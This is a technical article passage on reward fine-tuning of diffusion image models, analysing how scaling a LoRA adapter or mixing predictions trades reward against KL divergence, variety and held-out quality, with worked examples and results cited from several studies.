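A developer who already has a base model can add reward inputs without repeating the pretraining. Dufour and colleagues added them to an ordinary model for only the last 50,000 of 500,000 steps and reached 56 on GenEval and 6.22 on the aesthetic score, though ImageReward was 0.88 instead of 1.06. ParetoSlider takes even less compute. With two rewards, an epoch takes 18 minutes on six A100 processors, against 17.3 for an ordinary single-balance run, so it needs about half the training time of two specialists. Merging has the advantage when someone wants to add a reward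 later, because it needs only one new adapter and the old ones remain usable, whereas a model with a trained-in control has to learn the new input.

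## How distance in weights relates to change in the images

Halving the adapter scale exactly halves the weight change, but it does not necessarily halve the change in the images. For a small update, simple rules relate the two changes, and these rules are the main theoretical reason to expect the benefit of scaling down an adapter to outweigh the loss in reward. The rules become less accurate as the update grows, and an overoptimized adapter is likely to be a large update.

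### The effect on a single prediction

Fix a noisy image $x_t$, a prompt and a step, and let only $s$ vary. The network's prediction is then a function of one number, and we can expand it around the base model:

$$\epsilon_s(x_t) = \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t) + s\,d(x_t) + \tfrac12 s^2 q(x_t) + \dots$$

Here $d$ is the rate at which the prediction changes with $s$ at $s = 0$, and $q$ measures how that rate changes as $s$ increases. Anyone with the adapter can estimate $d$ by running the network at $s = 0$ and $s = 0.01$, subtracting the first prediction from the second and dividing by 0.01.

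As long as the $q$ term is negligible, the change in the prediction is proportional to $s$ and its squared length is proportional to $s^2$. A scale of 0.75 then keeps 75% of the change and 56% of its squared length, and a scale of 0.5 keeps 50% and 25%.

### From predictions to a KL divergence

Some samplers add fresh noise at every step. The network's prediction sets the mean $m$ of the next, slightly cleaner array, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation $\eta_t$. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means over twice the variance, so the scaled model's divergence from the base model at one step is

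$$\mathrm{KL}_t(s) = \frac{\lVert m_s - m_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}{2\eta_t^2}$$

The mean is a linear function of the prediction, so this quantity also grows as $s^2$.

A large KL divergence does not necessarily mean a visible change in the image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. If an adapter shifts the mean of each number by 1% of the step's noise standard deviation, the KL for that step is $16{,}384 \times 0.01^2 / 2 \approx 0.8$.

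Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, wanted to penalize the KL between final images, because only the final image matters to the user. Computing it would require the probability of each image, which means adding up every path of noisy arrays that could lead to it, and that sum has no closed form. They proved that the per-step divergences give an upper bound:

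$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_s(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\big) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}_t(s)\big]$$

The expectation is over noisy images that the scaled model produces. The bound follows from comparing the two models' full paths from noise to image. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the KL between their paths equals the sum on the right. This path KL also equals the KL between final images plus the average KL between the paths that lead to a given image. The second term can't be negative, so the sum is at least as large as the KL between final images.

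The bound is loose when two models produce the same distribution of images through different sampling steps. Suppose sampling has two steps, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and tuning adds 1 to the mean of the first step and subtracts 1 from the mean of the second. Each step contributes a KL of 0.5, for a total of 1, yet the final images have exactly the same distribution as before. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object to the usual drift penalty because it penalizes changes in how the model samples even when the distribution of images stays the same.

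### An example with an exact solution

The rules hold exactly in a model simple enough to solve by hand. In this model, an "image" is a single number $x$, produced by adding one weight to noise drawn from $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The base weight is 0, so the base distribution is also $N(0,1)$. The reward is $x$ itself. Fine-tuning raises the weight to 2, so the tuned distribution is $N(2,1)$.

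| Adapter scale $s$ | Distribution | Average reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $N(2,1)$ | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | $N(1.5,1)$ | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | $N(1,1)$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | $N(0,1)$ | 0 | 0 |

The average reward is $2s$ and the KL is $2s^2$. Reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.75 lowers the reward by 0.5 and the KL by 0.875. Reducing $s$ from 0.25 to 0 lowers the reward by the same amount but the KL by only 0.125.

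In this example, weight scaling, prediction mixing and a larger KL coefficient all produce the same family of models, so it makes no difference which one a developer picks. Mixing the two models' predictions with weight $w$ targets the geometric average of $N(0,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, which is $N(2w,1)$. The tuned model is also the exact optimum of KL-penalized training at $\beta = 0.5$. Doubling the coefficient to 1 gives $N(1,1)$, which matches the $\beta/w$ rule of Jin and colleagues.

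The agreement depends on tuning having moved the distribution without changing its shape. If the weight instead multiplies the noise, and tuning has reduced the weight from 1 to 0.1, the three remedies produce quite different amounts of variety. Halfway along the line the weight is 0.55, so the images have a standard deviation of 0.55. For the same two distributions, mixing scores at $w = 0.5$ in a sampler without fresh noise gave a standard deviation of 0.32, and the $\beta/w$ formula gave 0.14.

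The collapsed example also shows that KL can understate the loss of variety. Reducing $s$ to $0.5$ lowers the KL from the base model to 0.25, or 14% of its full value of 1.81, but restores only half of the lost spread. For a small update, the KL grows as $s^2$, whereas spread, like reward, usually changes in proportion to $s$. Halving the scale of a small update therefore removes three quarters of the KL but only about half of the loss of variety.

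### Why samplers without fresh noise need another measure

DDIM adds no noise after the start, so the network's prediction fixes the next array at a single point. The KL between two different points is infinite, and the formula fails because it divides by $\eta_t$, which is zero. The KL between the two models' distributions of final images can still be finite, because the random starting noise spreads the images out.

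Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, faced this problem because flow models normally sample without fresh noise. They changed the sampler to add noise at every step and adjusted its direction of motion so that, in theory, the distribution at each noise level stays the same. With $t$ running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (clean image), a step size $\Delta t$ and a noise strength $g_t$, the per-step KL becomes

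$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{g_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{g_t}\right)^2 \lVert v_s - v_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity. They set $g_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, and the constant $a$ controls how much noise the sampler adds. Substituting this gives a factor of $(1-t)/t$, so the same change in velocity counts 81 times as much at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. This penalty is weakest in the early steps, which roughly set the composition.

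We can use this formula to test the bound on the one-number example. For base $N(0,1)$ and tuned $N(2,1)$, the two exact velocities at noise level $t$ differ by $2t/((1-t)^2+t^2)$ in size. Adding up very small steps gives

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{a}{2}+\tfrac1a\right)^2 \int_0^1 \frac{4\,t(1-t)}{\big((1-t)^2+t^2\big)^2}\,dt = \left(\tfrac{a}{2}+\tfrac1a\right)^2$$

| Sampler noise $a$ | Summed per-step KL | KL between final images |
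|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.06 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 2 |

The weights and the final images are the same in every row. The bound is exact at $a = \sqrt2$ and grows without limit as $a$ goes to zero. The summed KL therefore depends on both the adapter and the sampler, and its value means little without the sampler's noise setting. The $s^2$ law holds in every row, so halving the adapter's strength divides the sum by four whatever the value of $a$.

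Papers on reward-tuned diffusion models often use "KL" to mean a squared difference between the tuned and base noise predictions. Clark and colleagues sampled with DDIM and penalized this difference at the last denoising step. Jena and colleagues summed it over the steps and multiplied the sum by a single coefficient $\lambda$, without dividing by a step variance. Both are sensible measures of drift in the predictions, but neither gives the KL between the distributions of final images, and their values are not comparable with each other.

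They are also hard to compare across models. With $\lambda = 10$, Jena and colleagues got high-quality images from SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at $\lambda = 0.1$. The two networks have the same basic design and differ mainly in size and in the extra information they receive.

One alternative is to generate images from both models with the same seeds and measure how much the two images in each pair differ. This works with any sampler, but it measures change in individual images rather than in the distribution. If fine-tuning only changed which seed produced which image, the measured difference would be large even though the distribution stayed exactly the same.

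Comparing two collections of images avoids that problem. FID does this with image features, and Passaro and colleagues also use a version of maximum mean discrepancy that needs no feature network:

$$D(p, q) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - y\rVert^b - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x - x'\rVert^b - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert y - y'\rVert^b$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent images from one model, $y$ and $y'$ are independent images from the other, and $b$ lies between 0 and 2. The first term is large when the two collections are far apart, and the other terms correct for the spread within each. $b$ must be less than 2 because at $b = 2$ the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two average images, which would not change if one model's images collapsed around the same average.

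### What happens when layers multiply

The first-order rule fails when adapted layers feed into each other. Take a network with two layers that each multiply their input by 1, and let fine-tuning add 1 to both weights. For an input of 1, the base output is 1 and the tuned output is $2 \times 2 = 4$. With an adapter scale of $s$, the output is

$$(1+s)(1+s) = 1 + 2s + s^2$$

At $s = 0.5$ the scaled weights give 2.25, while an equal mix of the two outputs gives 2.5. The second layer's update acts on the first layer's update, so scaling both by $s$ scales this interaction by $s^2$. If the updates are $d_1$ and $d_2$ instead of 1, the scaled network's output is lower than the mixture by $s(1-s)\,d_1 d_2$. At half strength, the gap is 0.0025 when both updates are 0.1, which is about 2% of the mixture's change from the base output, compared with 17% when both updates are 1.

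Depth makes this worse. Suppose fine-tuning increases the gain of each of ten successive layers by 10%. The tuned output is then $1.1^{10} \approx 2.59$ times the base output, and the half-strength output is $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times the base output, which keeps 39% of the change instead of 50%. Skip connections and normalization layers usually limit such growth in real networks, so the example overstates the effect, but it shows that small changes in each layer don't guarantee that the output changes almost linearly with adapter strength.

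At intermediate strengths, the output can even fall outside the range between the base and tuned outputs. If fine-tuning raises one layer's weight from 1 to 2 and lowers the next layer's from 1 to 0.5, the base and tuned models both output 1 for an input of 1, but at half strength the output is $1.5 \times 0.75 = 1.125$. The two updates compensate for each other at full strength, but not when a user scales both by the same factor.

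Mixing predictions removes this problem within a single step, since the mixed prediction is linear in $w$. The final image is still not linear in $w$, because each step's output is the next step's input. The same compounding affects a scaled adapter. In the partial-chain experiments of Clark and colleagues, a full-strength adapter had to run for at least the last 10 to 20 of 50 steps to change the images substantially. The weights were the same distance from the base model whenever the adapter was on, so the difference in the images came entirely from the number of steps that used the adapter.

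### Whether scaling solves a regularized problem

Clark and colleagues proposed adapter scaling because it worked. Jena and colleagues later tried to justify it by showing that a scaled adapter is also the solution to a training problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If so, shrinking the adapter after training would at least approximate training with the penalty.

Training minimizes $f(\theta)$, the negative average reward. Their lemma assumes that training has reached a minimum $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ where $f$ is locally convex, meaning that it curves upward or stays flat in every direction. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix that describes this curvature.

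1. Approximate the objective around the minimum by $f(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) + (\theta - \theta_{\text{tuned}})^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{tuned}})$.
2. Add a penalty of strength $\kappa$ on distance from the base weights, $\kappa\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})$.
3. Set the gradient of the total to zero, which gives $H(\theta - \theta_{\text{tuned}}) + \kappa H(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}}) = 0$.
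4. Cancel $H$ and solve:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{1+\kappa}\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This is the tuned model with adapter scale $s = 1/(1+\kappa)$. A penalty strength of $\kappa = 1$ gives $s = 0.5$, and $\kappa = 1/3$ gives $s = 0.75$.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on an unusual penalty. It is labeled Tikhonov, or $L_2$, regularization in the lemma, which normally means the plain squared distance between the weights, but the penalty in the proof scales each direction by how sharply the reward curves along it. With a plain penalty of strength $\kappa$, a direction of curvature $h$ keeps a share $h/(h+\kappa)$ of its update.

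| Curvature of the reward | Share kept, plain penalty of strength 1 | Share kept, Hessian-weighted penalty of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

A plain penalty on distance from the base weights discards the parts of the update that hardly affect the reward and keeps the parts that affect it most, while uniform scaling shrinks every part by the same factor. Two models could therefore be equally far from the base weights but retain very different parts of the update.

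A KL penalty also differs from uniform scaling because it can shrink some directions of the update more than others. Near the base model, a weight change $\delta$ produces a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is again the Fisher information. If $H$ and $F$ have the same principal directions, a penalty with coefficient $\beta$ keeps a fraction $h/(h+\beta f)$ of the update along each one, where $h$ and $f$ are the reward curvature and Fisher information in that direction. For example, suppose two directions both have reward curvature 1, but one has Fisher information 10 and the other 0.1. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty keeps 9% of the update along the first, which changes the images a lot, and 91% along the second, which barely changes them. Uniform scaling would match the penalty only if $F$ were proportional to $H$, and there is no reason to expect that from a reward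 that leaves out much of what people value in an image.

The other assumptions are also doubtful for real adapters. Jena and colleagues stopped each training run after four hours, and Clark and colleagues after a fixed number of steps, so neither guaranteed that the gradient had reached zero. If it hadn't, the lemma's solutions would lie on the line from the base model to the true minimum, which might not pass through the developer's adapter. The proof also uses the curvature at the tuned model to describe the reward back to the base model, and a long training run increases that distance.

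Scaling can also give the KL-penalized optimum where the lemma does not apply. In the one-number example, the reward rises linearly with the weight, so $f$ has no minimum and no curvature, as the lemma requires, yet scaling gives exactly that optimum. The lemma identifies one special case in which scaling is a form of regularization, so it does not show that a scaled adapter generally matches a model trained with a penalty.

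### Why equal distances can have unequal effects

The length of an update is a poor guide to how much it changes the output distribution, because the Fisher information differs between directions. For example, two updates of length 1, along directions with Fisher information 10 and 0.1, have KL divergences from the base model of about 5 and 0.05.

Even within a single layer, two LoRA updates with the same norm can change the output by very different amounts. LoRA adds $BAx$ to the layer's output, so the effect depends on how large the input $x$ is along the rows of $A$. Suppose typical inputs look like $(10, 0.1)$ and two adapters share the same $B$. The adapter with $A = (1, 0)$ adds $10B$ to the output, while the one with $A = (0, 1)$ adds $0.1B$, even though both updates have the same norm.

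Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, measured this kind of gap in language models. They used GRPO to tune Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on math problems, freezing $A$ and training only a small, fixed set of entries in $B$. In some runs they chose these entries at random, and in others they chose entries with consistently large gradients. At each checkpoint they compared the size of the weight change with how much the model's 25 most likely next tokens differed from the base model's.

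Random entries moved by a similar total amount but left the predictions almost unchanged. The selected entries changed the predictions more, for their size, than a full LoRA adapter did. Accuracy followed the same pattern. On grade-school math problems, the smallest model scored 9.5% before tuning, 9.8% after tuning 10,000 random entries, 64.2% after tuning 10,000 selected entries, and 62.8% with the full adapter.

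Their explanation is that GRPO gradients point in nearly unrelated directions from one step to the next, so most of the movement cancels out or drifts without a consistent direction. If diffusion models tuned with GRPO behave the same way, some of an adapter's norm could come from this drift, which would change the images little. DRaFT computes its gradient directly through the reward model, so its updates may point in more consistent directions.

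The position of a change in the network also matters. In these models, 70% to 98% of the selected entries were in the first five layers, but the predictions differed most from the base model's in the last layers. The early changes had compounded through the network, as in the stacked-layer example. A total weight norm adds up all the layers, so it can't show where the changes are.

### What happens when users scale diffusion adapters

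The most detailed evidence about how weights relate to outputs in diffusion models comes from video adapters unrelated to rewards. *DART* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took LoRA adapters made for a 40-step video model, for purposes such as aerial camera motion, and attached them to a distilled four-step version. The researchers measured how well the directions in the two models' weights lined up for each adapter. The mismatch was nearly the same, about 0.27%, for all six adapters they kept. Yet the videos' quality scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, and some adapters kept part of their intended effect while others had the opposite effect.

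They also tried the simplest repair, shrinking every adapter by the same factor. On their scale for the retained effect, 1 means the adapter's full effect on the original model, and a negative number means an effect in the wrong direction.

| Adapter scale | Quality | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.924 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.901 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.903 | −0.46 |

If the effect were proportional to the adapter's scale, the retained effect at a scale of 0.75 would be about −0.35. The measured effect was positive, and quality was slightly lower than at full strength, so neither measure changed steadily with scale. In this real diffusion model, scaling an adapter down by a quarter did not simply remove a quarter of its effect. However, the scores average only six adapters, and these were attached to a model they had not been trained on, where we would expect unusual behavior. A reward adapter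 on its own base model should behave more predictably.

Li and colleagues therefore scaled different parts of the update differently. They first rotated each adapter to fit the distilled model's weights, then split it into rank-one pieces. For each piece, they moved the weights slightly in both directions and recorded how the network's output changed, which measures the first-order term $d$ directly. They then chose a coefficient for each piece so that the combined response resembled the adapter's effect on the original model. The result scored 0.923 for quality and 0.13 for retained effect. A single scale of 0.75 had kept almost as much of the effect, so the benefit was mostly in quality.

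The same technique could help with an overoptimized reward adapter. A developer could measure how much each piece changes the predictions and a held-out reward, then shrink the pieces that change the images a lot for little benefit. The adapter would then leave the straight line between its original weights and the base model, and the effect would be closer to that of a KL penalty. This would be harder than what Li and colleagues did, because they had a known target, the adapter's behavior on its original model, while nobody knows in advance which parts of a reward adapter are harmful.

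For reward-tuned image models, the measurements are less direct. Jena and colleagues measured FID, recall and spectral distance at a range of adapter scales, but plotted them against reward rather than $s$, so their plots do not test the $s^2$ law. Passaro and colleagues compared models only by their images. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the same GenEval score of 0.95 in several ways, all with a penalty on changes in velocity. With a penalty coefficient of 2, the ordinary method gave an FID from the base model of 117.0 and a variety score of 0.170, compared with 0.302 for the base model. Adding a reward for variety gave an FID of 114.6 and a variety score of 0.218. So two models' images can be about equally far from the base model's and still differ noticeably in variety.

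There is also no settled theory of how far the first-order rule extends. Researchers often study fine-tuning by assuming that the network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that several earlier studies that assumed this did not measure how close the network stays. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that LoRA training is harder to analyze when the approximation does not hold, and that the few existing results mostly cover very special cases, such as rank-one adapters.

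A developer can check a particular adapter fairly cheaply:

1. Generate images with the base model for 100 prompts and store the noisy array at each of the 50 steps.
2. Run the network on every stored array at $s$ = 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
3. For each nonzero $s$, divide the average squared change in the prediction by $s^2$.

This takes 30,000 runs of the network, about as many as generating 600 images without classifier-free guidance. If the ratio stays constant up to $s = 1$, the size of the change in each prediction follows the first-order rule on those arrays. Comparing the scaled predictions with mixtures at $w = s$ would then show whether the method that needs less computation can replace the other. If the ratio rises or falls sharply, a value of $s$ that worked for one adapter is a poor guide to the next, and the developer has to choose $s$ by looking at images.

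## How smoothly reward and quality trade off along the path

A user of the adapter scale $s$ mostly needs to know how the images' scores change between the base model ($s = 0$) and the tuned model ($s = 1$). A "smooth" path could mean that a small change in $s$ never changes the images abruptly, that the training reward rises steadily with $s$, or that held-out quality rises to a single peak and then falls. The last kind of smoothness is the most useful. Evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others, since quality can decline along the whole path without any abrupt jumps.

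### Why a peak between the ends matters

Shrinking the adapter beats both the base model and the fine-tuned model only when held-out quality peaks between $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. If quality rises all the way to $s = 1$, shrinking the adapter only lowers it. If quality falls all the way, the base model is best by that measure.

Suppose the useful part of an update adds $6s$ points of quality and the harmful part removes $4s^2$, since damage that behaves like KL grows with the square of the scale:

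$$q(s) = 6s - 4s^2$$

Quality is 2 at both full and half strength and peaks at 2.25 at $s = 0.75$. The curve is flat near its peak, so $s = 0.65$ or $s = 0.85$ still gives 2.21, and a rough choice is good enough. Because there is only one peak, a few tests show which side of it a given scale is on, whereas a developer would need a fine grid to search a curve with several peaks.

The slope at the tuned model shows whether to weaken or strengthen the adapter. Here it is $6 - 8 = -2$, so the adapter is too strong. If the damage were only $2s^2$, the slope would be $+2$ and the peak would be at $s = 1.5$, so the developer would need to strengthen the adapter.

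Sometimes fine-tuning improves one measure a developer cares about and worsens another, and neither peaks between the base and fine-tuned models. The baseline, as for the classifiers, is to pick one of the two models at random for each image, which keeps equal shares of the gain and the loss. An intermediate setting is useful if it keeps a larger share of the gain than of the loss.

### Prediction mixing between the ends

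Jin and colleagues measured such a trade-off with prediction mixing, using a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned with GRPO to render legible text. A text-recognition program extracts the text from each image, and accuracy depends on how many letters must change to turn it into the requested text. The last two columns compare each change from the base model with the full change at $w = 1$.

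| $w$ | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | Share of accuracy gain | Share of aesthetic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.543 | 5.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 | 71% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.838 | 5.25 | 86% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.886 | 5.20 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 | 107% | 135% |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 | 113% | 200% |

Both scores change steadily. At $w = 0.4$, the mixture keeps about 71% of the accuracy gain with 60% of the aesthetic loss, which is slightly better than the random baseline. Using the tuned model for a randomly chosen 71% of images would give the same accuracy and an aesthetic score of 5.26, compared with 5.28 for the mixture. This 0.02 gap is uncertain because the published scores are rounded to 0.01.

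At equal weights, using the tuned model for 40% of images would give an accuracy of 0.680 and an aesthetic score of 5.32, so the mixture at $w = 0.4$ is better on accuracy but worse on aesthetics. The mixture therefore fails the prediction-mixing version of linear mode connectivity on one of the two measures, even though its overall trade-off is slightly better. Matching two methods on one score gives a better comparison than matching them on $w$.

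Jin and colleagues also mixed predictions from versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to produce images with larger or smaller JPEG files. For each setting, they divided each image's file size by the file size of the base model's image, then averaged the ratios over 180 pictures of animals.

| $w$ | Tuned for larger files | Tuned for smaller files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
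| 0.4 | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 1.6 | 1.43 | 0.18 |
| 2.2 | – | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 1.37 | – |

Between the endpoints, the effect is almost proportional to $w$. At $w = 0.4$ the two models keep 40% and 45% of their full effect, compared with 71% for text accuracy, so the same mixing weight can give different fractions of the full effect for different rewards. Accuracy may rise faster at first because it has a ceiling, and once most letters are right there is little left to correct.

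When training rewarded larger files, the file-size ratio was highest at $w = 1.6$ and had fallen by $w = 3.0$, so increasing $w$ can eventually reduce even the quantity that training maximized. So few settings were tested that the true peak could be anywhere between 1.0 and 3.0. File size also doesn't measure image quality. When Clark and colleagues overoptimized a similar reward, the images filled with fine texture and lost their meaning, and one octopus had more than eight arms.

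### Adapter scaling between the ends

The evidence for adapter scaling itself is weaker. Clark et al., Jena et al. and Jacq et al. all varied the scale of reward-tuned adapters, but they published plots without numerical scores for each scale. Clark et al. had the best design for finding a peak in held-out quality, because they trained on HPSv2 and evaluated the scaled models on PickScore. Jena et al. plotted the training reward against variety, which shows a trade-off but cannot reveal such a peak.

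Another limitation of the plots from Jacq and colleagues is that they show only Pareto-optimal results. If a middle scale had produced broken images with a poor reward, it would be missing from the front. A developer who wants to check for such scales needs to plot every scale tested.

The clearest published sweep of adapter scale on a diffusion model comes from Li and colleagues, who attached six video adapters to a faster, distilled model. Their full results are much less regular than the three scales discussed earlier suggest.

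| Adapter scale | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained effect | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.46 |

This curve has two peaks, at 0.25 and 0.75, and a developer who stopped searching at the first would miss the better result at the second. Video quality also fails the linear mode connectivity test, because it was lower at 0.75 than at either end.

The irregularity may partly be noise, because the dip at 0.5 is small compared with the spread between adapters. At full strength, the six adapters ranged from −1.27 to 0.34, and the worst one accounts for almost half of the average of −0.46. The adapters were also running on a model they had not been trained with. For both reasons, the sweep is weak evidence about reward adapters on their own base model.

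*LARA* (2026) gives a more regular example from language models, using small adapters that add a correction to the activations passed from layer to layer. As the multiplier on that correction rose from 0 to 1, perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, moved steadily from the base model's value to the trained model's. The paper explicitly does not claim that the intermediate settings are useful in themselves. A steady rise in a diffusion adapter's training reward doesn't show that its intermediate settings are useful either, because the reward would rise that way whether or not held-out quality peaked along the path.

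The available evidence therefore makes it plausible that reward and quality trade off gradually as a reward adapter is scaled, but it does not establish that held-out quality peaks before full strength. Developers often choose scales between about 0.5 and 0.75, which suggests such a peak, but they base those choices on looking at images, not on published measurements.

### Scales above 1

Some models are not tuned far enough during reward fine-tuning, which is a reason to go past the tuned model by using a scale above 1.

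Jin and colleagues tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned with PickScore as the reward. That training did not use ImageReward or the aesthetic score. The last column gives the percentage of images that score higher on ImageReward than the base model's image.

| $w$ | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Wins against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.75 | 5.97 | 0.99 | – |
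| 1.0 | 23.29 | 6.45 | 1.40 | 82.7% |
| 1.2 | 23.36 | 6.48 | 1.41 | 83.6% |
| 1.8 | 23.56 | 6.60 | 1.41 | 80.8% |
| 2.4 | 23.58 | 6.66 | 1.39 | 77.5% |
| 2.8 | 23.56 | 6.68 | 1.36 | – |

PickScore levels off after about $w = 1.8$, and the aesthetic score is still rising slightly at the end of the tested range. ImageReward stays flat up to about $w = 2$ and then declines. These scores give no reason to scale this model back to just below $w = 1$, but Jin and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 1. They also did not measure variety, so a collapsed model could get the same scores.

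The other models they tested also improved a little above 1:

- On GenEval, the score rose from 93.20% at $w = 1$ to 94.35% at $w = 1.4$, then slipped to 94.25% at $w = 1.6$.
- On filling in missing parts of images, a learned preference score rose from 0.358 to 0.368 at $w = 1.4$ and was 0.366 at $w = 1.6$.
- On Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuned directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images, ImageReward rose from 0.20 at $w = 1$ to 0.32 at $w = 2.4$. The base model scored −0.02, so the gain over it grew by more than half.

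As expected, exaggerating the change from tuning helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 most, since it had changed the least. The declines on the first two tasks are too small to locate a peak with confidence. But all these results come from models that could still improve on their training objective. An overoptimized adapter has already changed the model too much, and a setting above 1 would probably make the problem worse.

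Scaling adapter weights beyond their trained values is also risky because changes in successive layers can compound. In *LARA*, perplexity could overshoot when the multiplier went above 1, especially with adapters stacked across the depth of the network. A single adapter degraded gently. Diffusion adapters usually cover many layers, so they resemble the stacked case.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found a different use for going past the end of a path. They trained code-writing language models with rewards that were more or less easy to exploit. The loose reward accepted any program that passed small tests, so a slow program could earn full marks, while the strict reward also required it to handle large inputs. They then moved the weights past the strict model, directly away from the loose one:

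$$\theta = \theta_{\text{strict}} + k\,(\theta_{\text{strict}} - \theta_{\text{loose}})$$

Programs became faster as $k$ increased, but more answers were wrong. At $k = 1$, on the 141 problems that both models solved, programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on average. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly constant between the two models and beyond either end for up to half the distance between them. Farther out, it fell as the model ran out of room to finish its answers. The range without this drop was narrower for a smaller model with 7 billion parameters.

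Moving back toward the base model removes good and bad changes together. An alternative is to move away from a deliberately hacked model, which targets the bad ones. For images, this would take two adapters trained from the same base in the same way, except that one reward is easier to exploit than the other. Whoever trains them would have to know which flaw to exaggerate, and the subtraction might also remove useful changes that accompany it.

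### Abrupt changes that averages hide

Average accuracy can rise smoothly along the path even when the result for each prompt changes abruptly. Suppose a prompt asks for three cats, and the base model draws two while the tuned model draws three. The number of cats is a whole number, so it has to switch from two to three at some point along the path. If the switching points for different prompts are spread evenly between $s = 0.2$ and $s = 0.8$, average accuracy rises linearly over that range.

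For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average ImageReward score barely changed between $w = 1$ and $w = 2.4$, going from 1.40 to 1.39, but the share of images that beat the base model's fell from 82.7% to 77.5%. More prompts produced images that scored lower than the base model's, while gains on other prompts kept the average steady.

Zheng and colleagues looked at individual problems along their path, including settings beyond both ends. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solved at every setting, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some, even though the overall solve rate was almost constant over much of the range.

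Some of that turnover must be chance, because each problem got only ten answers at each setting. A problem with a 5% chance of success on each try would count as solved about 40% of the time. But chance alone would make any two settings differ by roughly the same amount, whereas neighboring settings shared more than 80% of their solved problems and the most distant ones shared only about 55%. So moving along the path also gradually replaced some solved problems with others.

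For images, a developer can look for sudden changes by fixing the seed and comparing each image with the one at the next scale. The average difference will usually look small, so it is more useful to inspect the few pairs that changed most. If those pairs show a new layout or a missing object, testing more closely spaced scales around that point will show whether the change is sudden or the original steps were too large.

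A smooth average curve can also combine prompts that need different scales. If photographs look best at $s = 0.4$ and illustrations at $s = 0.9$, with equally curved peaks, the average over an even mix of the two will peak at 0.65, which suits neither. It helps to plot a separate curve for each broad type of prompt before choosing a single scale.

### Choosing a scale with a held-out reward

One way to choose a scale is to generate images at several values of $s$, score them with a reward model that was not used in training, and keep the value that scores best. However, this reward model and the one used in training may fail to penalize the same flaws.

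In the earlier example, true quality was $6s - 4s^2$ and peaked at $s = 0.75$. Suppose training also taught the model a trick, such as oversaturated color, that the held-out reward mistakes for quality and credits with $2s$ points. The developer then sees

$$6s - 4s^2 + 2s = 8s - 4s^2$$

which peaks at $s = 1$. The sweep seems to show that the adapter needs no shrinking. Whenever a shared flaw earns more credit as the adapter gets stronger, it pushes the chosen scale too high. If two held-out rewards disagree, the lower scale is therefore the safer choice, unless there is reason to think that the reward favoring it penalizes a real improvement.

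Liu and colleagues saw a severe loss of variety in the images when they tuned a model on PickScore without a KL penalty. Measured image quality did not drop, which they attribute to a likely overlap between PickScore and their evaluation metrics. A developer who chose $s$ by those quality metrics alone would have had no reason to scale the adapter back.

In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 results, the best $w$ depends on which score is used. PickScore was highest at $w = 2.6$, at 23.59, and the aesthetic score was highest at 2.6 and 2.8. The ImageReward win rate was highest at $w = 1.2$. Its one-point rise from $w = 1$ to $w = 1.2$ is too small to rely on, but its fall of about six points at larger $w$ is harder to dismiss.

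The held-out reward should differ from the training reward in both its training data and its underlying network. PickScore is a doubtful check on an HPSv2-trained model because both reward models start from the same version of CLIP. ImageReward is a better candidate because it builds on BLIP and was trained on different data. Sorokin and colleagues report that PickScore and ImageReward correlate less with HPS and MPS, and so add information when a model has overfit to a reward.

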